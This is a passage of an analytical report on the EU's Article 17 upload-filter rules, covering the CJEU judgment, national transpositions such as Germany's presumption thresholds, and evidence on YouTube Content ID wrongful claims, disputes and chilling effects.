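McNamee and Naranjo had also argued that a threat of liability was too vague to count as a restriction "provided for by law". The CJEU held instead that the restriction was in the directive itself, and that a law may use open terms such as "best efforts" so that it can keep up with technology. The Court added that respecting companies' freedom to run a business may even require letting them choose their own methods. It cited *Telekabel* for this, a ruling that McNamee and Naranjo had seen as supporting their position.

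Poland had suggested a law that would only require platforms to seek licences and to remove works after a notice. The Court agreed that this would restrict expression less, but thought it would protect copyright less effectively. Whether the restriction was proportionate then depended on the safeguards.

The Court read paragraph 7 as requiring a result, that lawful uploads stay available, whereas platforms only have to make "best efforts" against infringing ones. It repeated its position from *Netlog* that a filter which might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that, because of the ban on general monitoring, platforms cannot be required to block an upload if they would have to make an "independent assessment" of its content, and of any copyright exceptions, to find it unlawful. In some cases they may have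 to wait for a notice, which must contain enough information to show that the upload is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

A filter can probably still block a complete copy of a film, because there is little to assess. But if someone else's documentary includes twenty seconds of the film, a match does not show whether the use is lawful. The Court did not set a length or percentage that separates the two cases.

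The strict reading of paragraph 7 also cannot mean that a single mistake makes a filter illegal, because then no platform could use one. The Court described the complaints procedure as a remedy for cases in which platforms "nonetheless erroneously or unjustifiably block lawful content", so it evidently expected some mistakes. It did not say how many would make a filter illegal.

On general monitoring, the Court came closer to the Commission's view than to EDRi's. It accepted that platforms would check uploads in advance, which EDRi considered general monitoring, but found no breach. Its decision depended on how much legal judgment the platform would have to exercise.

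### EDRi's forecast of annulment

The open letter of October 2017 predicted that the Court would "almost certainly" reject a law that required filtering. That prediction was wrong about the law the EU adopted. The Court found that Article 17 does require filtering, at least by large platforms, but dismissed Poland's challenge to it.

But its signatories were writing about the Commission's 2016 draft, which lacked the protection of lawful uploads, the mandatory exceptions and the ban on general monitoring that the Court relied on heavily. The Court also said that a law restricting a fundamental right must itself contain clear rules and minimum safeguards, especially when the restriction is automated. The 2016 draft would have had trouble meeting that standard. The Court might still have upheld it, because it prefers any plausible reading that makes a law valid and could have tried to read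 the missing safeguards into the draft's vaguer wording.

Naranjo's claim that the final deal was the worst version so far looks less convincing after the judgment. He was right that platforms now faced stricter liability, but the final text was much better for users than the Commission's. Still, nobody could be sure in February 2019 that the Court would give paragraph 7 so much weight.

### The Commission's guidance

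Article 17 required the Commission to consult platforms, rightsholders and users' organisations and then issue guidance, which it published in June 2021, ten months before the judgment. According to *Commission unveils Article 17 Guidance* (2021), the Commission recommended that platforms automatically block only "manifestly infringing" uploads, such as exact copies of entire works or copies with only technical alterations. COMMUNIA explained that a person had to review any other upload before the platform could remove it. The Commission also wrote that restoring lawful uploads after a complaint was not enough.

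The Commission's guidance then added a large exception, allowing rightsholders to "earmark" works whose unauthorised availability might cause them significant economic harm. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a platform that ignored an earmark and left such an upload online would be presumed to have broken its best-efforts duty until it proved otherwise. COMMUNIA's *A closer look at the final Commission guidance* objected that rightsholders could now force automatic blocking whenever they liked. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Commission back-tracks on user rights in Article 17 Guidance* expected them to earmark all or most of their works, and pointed out that the Commission had just weakened the principle it was using to defend Article 17 in the Polish case.

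The guidance is not binding, and the Commission acknowledged that the guidance might need review after the judgment. If earmarking leads to automatic blocking, it is hard to reconcile with the judgment. The Court said that platforms cannot be required to block uploads that need an independent assessment, and it made no exception for valuable works.

### How the member states wrote it into law

The Court left member states to find a fair balance when they transposed Article 17, and most of them left that to platforms. Teresa Nobre compared the laws of all 27 states for COMMUNIA in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) and found that 19 had merely restated the rule that platforms must not block lawful uploads. Italy, Lithuania and Spain had no safeguard that applies before a block. Only Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany and Sweden had written specific ones. Nobre relied partly on machine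 translations and did not check her findings systematically with national experts, so she may have misclassified some countries. COMMUNIA campaigned against Article 13 alongside EDRi and wants more countries to follow the German model.

The safeguards differ widely. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2024), an earlier version of the comparison, describes a Swedish rule that allows automatic blocking only if an upload very probably infringes copyright. Czechia limits blocking to uploads that are identical or equivalent to the protected work. Bulgaria forbids platforms from blocking anything that does not infringe, which doesn't help them decide what infringes.

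Germany tried to write a rule that software could apply. Under German law, platforms may not automatically block an upload that is presumed lawful. To qualify, the upload must use less than half of the original work, combine it with other content, and be a minor use. For a non-commercial upload, minor means less than 15 seconds of audio or video, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of graphics. A user who exceeds these limits, or who earns significant revenue from the upload, can still prevent automatic blocking by flagging the upload as covered by an exception.

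Rightsholders have some protection too. The presumption does not apply to a film until its first public showing ends. A "trusted" rightsholder can demand immediate removal of an upload that it considers clearly infringing and commercially harmful. Users who repeatedly flag uploads wrongly can temporarily lose the right to flag, and rightsholders who abuse blocking requests can lose access to the blocking procedures. Anyone who negligently or deliberately claims somebody else's work must compensate the user and the platform.

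These limits are a compromise, and the presumption will sometimes be wrong. It can protect a 12-second clip that serves no purpose recognised by copyright law, and it does not cover a 40-second quotation that a court would allow. In 2019 the German government promised to aim for a law without upload filters, but this law is written on the assumption that platforms will use them, and it specifies which matches they should leave alone.

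### One film clip under two laws

Suppose a critic posts a ten-minute video reviewing a film that is already in cinemas. The video includes a 12-second clip from the film and earns the critic nothing. The studio has refused the platform a licence, supplied a reference file and asked the platform to block matches, and the filter finds the clip.

In Ireland, one of the 19 countries that restated the directive's rule, the platform must make best efforts to keep the film off its service, but must not block a lawful review. The statute does not specify what the platform should do when it detects the clip. Under the Court's ruling, nobody can require it to block the clip automatically, because someone has to judge whether the critic is using it for the review. Under the Commission's guidance, the platform should not block the clip until a person has checked it, unless the studio has earmarked the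 film. If the platform blocks it anyway, the critic can complain or go to court. Nobre does not list Ireland among the countries with specific sanctions for platforms that over-block, so blocking the clip may still look less risky than leaving it up.

In Germany, the video meets every condition for the presumption, and the platform has to leave it up. Small changes to the facts produce different results:

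| Change to the example | Result under the German law |
|---|---|
| The clip lasts 40 seconds | The critic loses the presumption but can flag the clip as a quotation, which prevents automatic blocking |
| The critic earns significant revenue from the video | Flagging again prevents automatic blocking |
| The film has not yet had its first public showing | Neither the presumption nor flagging protects the clip from automatic blocking |
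| A trusted studio considers the clip evidently infringing and commercially harmful | The studio can demand its immediate removal |

The critic would be worst off in Italy, Lithuania or Spain. COMMUNIA reported in 2024 that these countries require a disputed upload to stay down while the platform considers the complaint. COMMUNIA thought their laws, all passed before the judgment, clearly contradicted it, and called on the Commission to challenge them. Two years later, Nobre still listed all three countries as having no safeguard that applies before an upload is blocked.

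### What counts as a pastiche

Paragraph 7 changed national law on caricature, parody and pastiche. Before the directive, only nine member states had fully implemented the copyright exception for these purposes, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog. Nobre counts 24 that now cover all three, although five of them (Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, Italy and Sweden) do so only for uploads to the platforms that Article 17 regulates. Czechia, Latvia and Spain still leave out at least one purpose. Parliament's claim that the directive would make memes safer was therefore partly right, at least about the written law.

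However, the exact meaning of "pastiche" was unclear. Germany added a pastiche exception when it transposed the directive and, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, did not limit it to online uses. This reopened an old dispute over the music producer Moses Pelham's unlicensed sample of a recording by the band Kraftwerk, and a German court asked the Court of Justice to define the term.

The Court answered on 14 April 2026. According to Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026), a law firm's summary, a pastiche must evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them, and must use their characteristic, copyright-protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with those works. Szczepanski's *Kraftwerk Case* (2026) adds that some sampling can qualify but plagiarism cannot, and that the exception does not cover every creative reuse.

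The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) notes that the case concerned the pastiche exception in the 2001 copyright directive. Article 17 refers to "existing" exceptions and also uses the word "pastiche", so the court's definition should apply to uploads too. Rightsholders can use the definition against people who call any remix a pastiche, but it also makes automatic blocking of remixes harder to justify. A filter can find the sample, but deciding whether the new track is in a creative dialogue with the old one requires an independent assessment.

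### The 2026 review

The directive did not allow the European Commission to begin its review before June 2026, and the Commission said in 2024 that an overall assessment of Article 17 would have to wait for that review. It began collecting evidence slightly early, through a call for evidence that ran from 13 May to 25 June, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*. The Authors' Rights Initiative, a German creators' group, counted 432 responding organisations in its *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026). In one of the critical submissions, *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), European Pirates complained, as COMMUNIA had, that only some member states protect users meaningfully.

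The Commission ran a separate survey on the 2019 directive until 14 June. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* reported that the form let respondents identify themselves as one of ten kinds of rightsholder representative but had no category for end users.

Article 17 does not seem to be a priority for new legislation. The call for evidence also covered a possible new directive, which OPI expects the Commission to propose during 2027. *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026) lists the Commission's concerns as generative AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and producers, and research. A further consultation from 29 September to 3 November, announced in *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* (2026), was limited to the same four subjects. Voss has also turned to AI, steering a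 resolution on copyright and generative AI through Parliament in March 2026. The Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was preparing the review of the directive. The reply discusses AI training and press publishers at length but does not mention upload filters.

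## What is known about wrongful blocking, appeals and smaller platforms

When Parliament passed the directive in March 2019, neither side had good numbers on how often filters block lawful uploads. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Automated anti-piracy systems* (2019), published nine days after the vote, noted that empirical research had mostly studied takedown notices rather than filters. There is more evidence now, but most of it concerns YouTube, which was filtering uploads long before Article 17 and does so worldwide.

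### A filter that is right 99% of the time

An invented example shows why a filter's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its blocks are wrong. Suppose people upload 100,000 videos, of which 1% infringe copyright, and a filter judges 99% of both the infringing and the lawful ones correctly. It blocks 990 of the 1,000 infringing videos. It also blocks 1% of the 99,000 lawful videos, which is another 990. Half of its blocks are therefore wrong. The result depends heavily on how common infringement is:

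| Share of uploads that infringe | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |

Real filters do not make mistakes this evenly. Matching software will rarely find anything in a silent holiday video, although strange matches do happen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that Content ID had flagged ten hours of machine-generated static five times, and an hour of a cat purring. EFF thought filters more often go wrong on uploads that lawfully use part of somebody else's work. To learn how common these mistakes are, a platform would need people to judge a random sample of its matches.

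### YouTube's claims and disputes

YouTube's copyright transparency reports come closest to a public record of a filter's mistakes. They count Content ID claims and the disputes uploaders file against those claims. YouTube (2021) covered the first half of 2021, and YouTube later published a more detailed breakdown for the second half of 2023. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the figures for 2025.

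| Period | Content ID claims | Claims disputed | Disputes won by uploaders | Claims overturned by disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2021 | 723 million | 3.7 million (0.51%) | Over 60% | At least 2.2 million |
| July to December 2023 | 1,016 million | 4.2 million (0.41%) | 66% | 2.8 million |
| All of 2025 | 2,503 million | 12.8 million (0.51%) | 67% | About 8.7 million |

The 2021 and 2025 totals in the last column are the number of disputes multiplied by the share that uploaders won. In 2025, uploaders overturned roughly 24,000 claims a day, or about one in 290.

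Paul Keller of Open Future, quoted in Techdirt's *The Copyright Industry Wants Everything Filtered As It Is Uploaded*, concluded from the 2021 figures that Content ID had produced at least 2.2 million unjustified actions in six months. This is too confident, because some of those uploads may have infringed copyright. An uploader also wins a dispute if the rightsholder doesn't respond within 30 days. But the rightsholder decides the outcome, so some uploaders who lost may have been right, and Keller pointed out that people with a good case may never file a dispute.

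### Why so few uploaders dispute a claim

A dispute rate of 0.5% would result if 0.5% of claims were wrong and every affected uploader objected, or if 10% were wrong and one affected uploader in twenty objected. We cannot tell from the rate alone which is closer to the truth.

In the second half of 2023, rightsholders rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders did not appeal in 94% of these cases. Of all appeals in that period, 54% succeeded, a figure that also counts appeals from uploaders who had skipped the dispute stage because their video was blocked. TorrentFreak reported that in 2025, people who appealed after a rejection won 75% of the time. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the others would have won less often. But if a quarter of the people who gave up in late 2023 had appealed and won, they would have overturned another 330,000 claims.

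Appealing is also risky. To reject an appeal, a rightsholder has to file a formal removal request, which can leave the uploader with a copyright strike, a penalty against their account. YouTube lets rightsholders schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video. In 84% of the appeals that failed in late 2023, the uploader did one or the other. Some of these uploaders presumably realised they had no case, but others may have had a good one and decided not to risk their channel.

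People object much more often when they have more to lose. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rightsholders requested through YouTube's public web form in 2025, about twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. The rates also differ partly because the form attracts more abuse. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests to be likely false claims of ownership. In late 2023 YouTube forwarded only 21% of these formal objections to the rightsholder. It rejects objections that lack legally required details or do not explain why the uploader may use the material.

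Whether uploaders stay on YouTube is not a good measure of their satisfaction either. EFF argued in response to the first report that people could not show their anger by leaving, because YouTube was "the only game in town".

Claims made by hand are not obviously more reliable than automatic ones. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 1.13% of rightsholders' manual claims and 0.54% of automatic ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because rightsholders use the manual tool for videos that the software missed, including some with very brief uses of their work.

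### Lost income and blocked videos

Most Content ID claims do not block the video. In 2025, rightsholders chose to leave the video up and take the advertising money in over 90% of cases. A critic who loses the income from a lawful review is treated unfairly, but people can still watch the review. EDRi's campaign was mainly about blocking.

That leaves fewer than 250 million claims in 2025 that blocked or tracked a video. If the overturned claims had the same mix, fewer than 870,000 concerned blocking or tracking. The true number could be higher, since people whose videos were blocked have more reason to object than people who lost a few cents.

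The distinction also does not hold for some short videos. Since October 2024, YouTube has classed new vertical videos of up to three minutes as Shorts. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, it blocks any Short longer than a minute that has an active claim, whatever the rightsholder chose. A claim from a music label that only wants the advertising money can therefore take the video offline.

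### False claims of ownership

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID directly in *Out of Tune?* instead of relying on disputes. They uploaded several thousand videos privately and compared the system's response with what copyright law required. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers considered the technology advanced and attributed the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim rights they do not have.

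The 45% figure is the share of lawful videos flagged among those the researchers chose to upload, not the share of YouTube's claims that are wrong. As with the invented filter, the share of wrong claims also depends on how often ordinary users upload similar videos. A flag also doesn't necessarily block a video. Still, the system got so many test cases wrong that it is hard to believe only one claim in 290 is mistaken. The audit therefore makes reluctance to dispute claims a more likely explanation for at least part of the low dispute rate.

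The audit also points to wrongful claims that arise when somebody registers a work they do not own, even if the filter identifies the recording correctly. This problem got less attention in the campaign than parody did, and it can occur without fraud. YouTube described a news channel that supplied a reference file containing NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels using the footage, including NASA's own.

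YouTube limits the damage by restricting access to Content ID. In 2025 only 4,454 rightsholders used it, and they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. But Bechtold and his colleagues found that Content ID protected major labels' music more effectively than independent labels' music, and they mainly blamed the access rules. Article 17 protects any rightsholder who gives a platform the necessary information, which gives platforms a reason to open their filters to more people, any of whom could supply a bad reference file.

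### Signs of a chilling effect

Nobody can count the videos that people decided not to make, so the evidence on chilling effects comes mostly from uploaders' accounts of their own behaviour. This evidence is better for showing that the effect exists than for estimating its size.

Gizmodo's *YouTube’s Copyright Filter Is Crushing Video Critique* describes how the filter influenced the content of one critique. In 2020 Harry Brewis, who reviews films and television on YouTube, made a two-and-a-half-hour critique of the cartoon *RWBY*. The studio had set Content ID to block every match and expected critics to file a dispute, after which it would decide whether to approve the video and collect the advertising money. Brewis did not want the studio he was criticising to have that power, so he re-edited the video until no clip was longer than five seconds. This took a week and a half, and he paid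 a lawyer $1,000 to check that he was within his rights. The public did get to see the critique, but because Brewis had re-edited it instead of filing a dispute, no dispute would appear in YouTube's statistics.

Academic work suggests that Brewis is not unusual, at least among people who think about copyright. Kaye and Gray analysed 144 YouTube videos to learn how creators understand copyright law and try to reduce their risk. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines creators who publish videos contesting the claims against them. Both studies are about people who spoke up, so they may miss much of any chilling effect, which would be strongest among people who stayed silent.

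*Uploaders' perceptions of the German implementation of the EU copyright reform* (Doseva, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2022) relates more closely to Article 17. It is based on interviews with 19 German uploaders and an analysis of 17 written comments on the draft German law. The interviewees had from a few hundred to more than 5,000 subscribers, and all had received at least one Content ID match. Most thought copyright was necessary and did not reject filters outright, but they doubted that software could handle unclear cases. Several saw YouTube's appeals process as opaque and felt they were in a weaker position than rightsholders.

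Several of the uploaders welcomed Germany's option to flag a use as lawful, because the video would go online immediately instead of waiting for someone to unblock it. The uploaders were less impressed by the 15-second limit, which some considered arbitrary and too short to be useful. One written comment noted that an uploader could flag a quotation or parody but could not flag a work as out of copyright when somebody falsely claimed to own it, a gap that matters in light of the later audit.

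The interviewees minded YouTube's own filter less than a filter required by law, even if the technology was identical. They saw YouTube's filter as a condition of using the site and earning money there, but saw a legally required filter as a restriction on free expression. Surveys about "upload filters" therefore need careful interpretation, since people may be reacting to who imposed the filter rather than to what it does.

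Doseva and colleagues conducted the interviews between April and June 2021, while Germany was still writing its law. The interviews can show what uploaders feared and wanted, but not whether Article 17 changed anybody's behaviour. There were only 19 participants, chosen for variety, so the interviews also cannot show how common any opinion was.

### Police and Disney songs in Santa Ana

On the night of 4 April 2022, police in Santa Ana, California, played Disney songs loudly enough to wake the neighbours. According to EDRi, they did this because they knew YouTube's filter would block any video that recorded possible police abuse along with the music.

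EDRi used the incident to illustrate the risks of automated moderation. It shows that someone who does not want to be filmed can try to get the footage blocked by playing a famous song. But EDRi did not report that YouTube had blocked a recording, and Disney could have chosen to collect the advertising money instead. The incident is not evidence of what Article 17 has done, because it took place in the United States and involved a filter that YouTube had adopted voluntarily. The same trick could work in Europe, but the person filming would be entitled to have a human review the block.

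### What European data can show

Determining whether Article 17 increased over-blocking would require figures on how often platforms blocked lawful uploads before and after a country adopted it. A comparison between Germany and a country that merely copied the directive would be even better. YouTube's copyright reports are unsuitable for either comparison because they start in 2021, the year member states were supposed to transpose the directive, and their totals combine all countries. Content ID claims have since grown by about 73%, from 723 million in the first half of 2021 to an average of 1.25 billion per half-year in 2025, but this could simply reflect more uploads or more reference files.

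The Digital Services Act, a broader EU law on online platforms, has produced figures for Europe alone. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 422,018 copyright notices about YouTube in the first half of 2025, 57% of all legal notices the site received under the Act. People and companies submitted these notices about particular material. Takedown notices therefore remain common, but the count doesn't measure how many uploads a filter stopped.

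The Act also requires all but the smallest platforms to send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database, including their stated grounds and whether they used automation. These entries could help test EDRi's prediction that platforms would remove material under their terms of service instead of copyright law. But they don't show how much of the removed material was lawful, because they contain only the platforms' own accounts of their decisions.

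### Small and new platforms

EDRi's prediction that only the internet giants would survive should be easier to check than the number of videos people never made, because companies can be counted. The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) looked at the small new platforms that get lighter duties, but found very little.

Of the 23 member states that answered the Commission's questionnaire, only one had identified a platform that qualified. France had looked for such platforms and found only large ones. The Commission also consulted companies and trade groups and received 37 responses, 36 from rightsholders and their organisations and one from a group representing start-ups. No platforms responded. Three respondents named a total of six platforms that might qualify.

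There may be many more than six newcomers, because most member states had no register of these platforms and no procedure for finding them, and some thought the question should wait until somebody brought a complaint or a court case. The low count is therefore weak support for EDRi, although a market with room for newcomers should have more than six. Even a reliable count would not show what Article 17 had done without a comparable count from before the law, and start-ups that never launched because of the cost would not have answered the questionnaire.

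The start-up group said that removing unauthorised material could be particularly burdensome for small companies, which might need sophisticated technology to do it. Some rightsholders replied that every company could afford the technology. Neither side gave the European Commission any evidence. Rightsholders also complained that some platforms were changing their legal form to keep the lighter duties for longer, but offered only anecdotes.

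A few member states thought the lighter duties gave start-ups time to grow in a market dominated by a few very large companies. The Commission concluded that it had too little evidence to say much more, partly because many countries had transposed the directive late, one as recently as August 2024. Its paper also left out the platforms for which EDRi's prediction matters most, the small sites that are too old for the lighter duties. The Commission did not ask how many of them had closed, sold themselves to a larger competitor or stopped accepting uploads.
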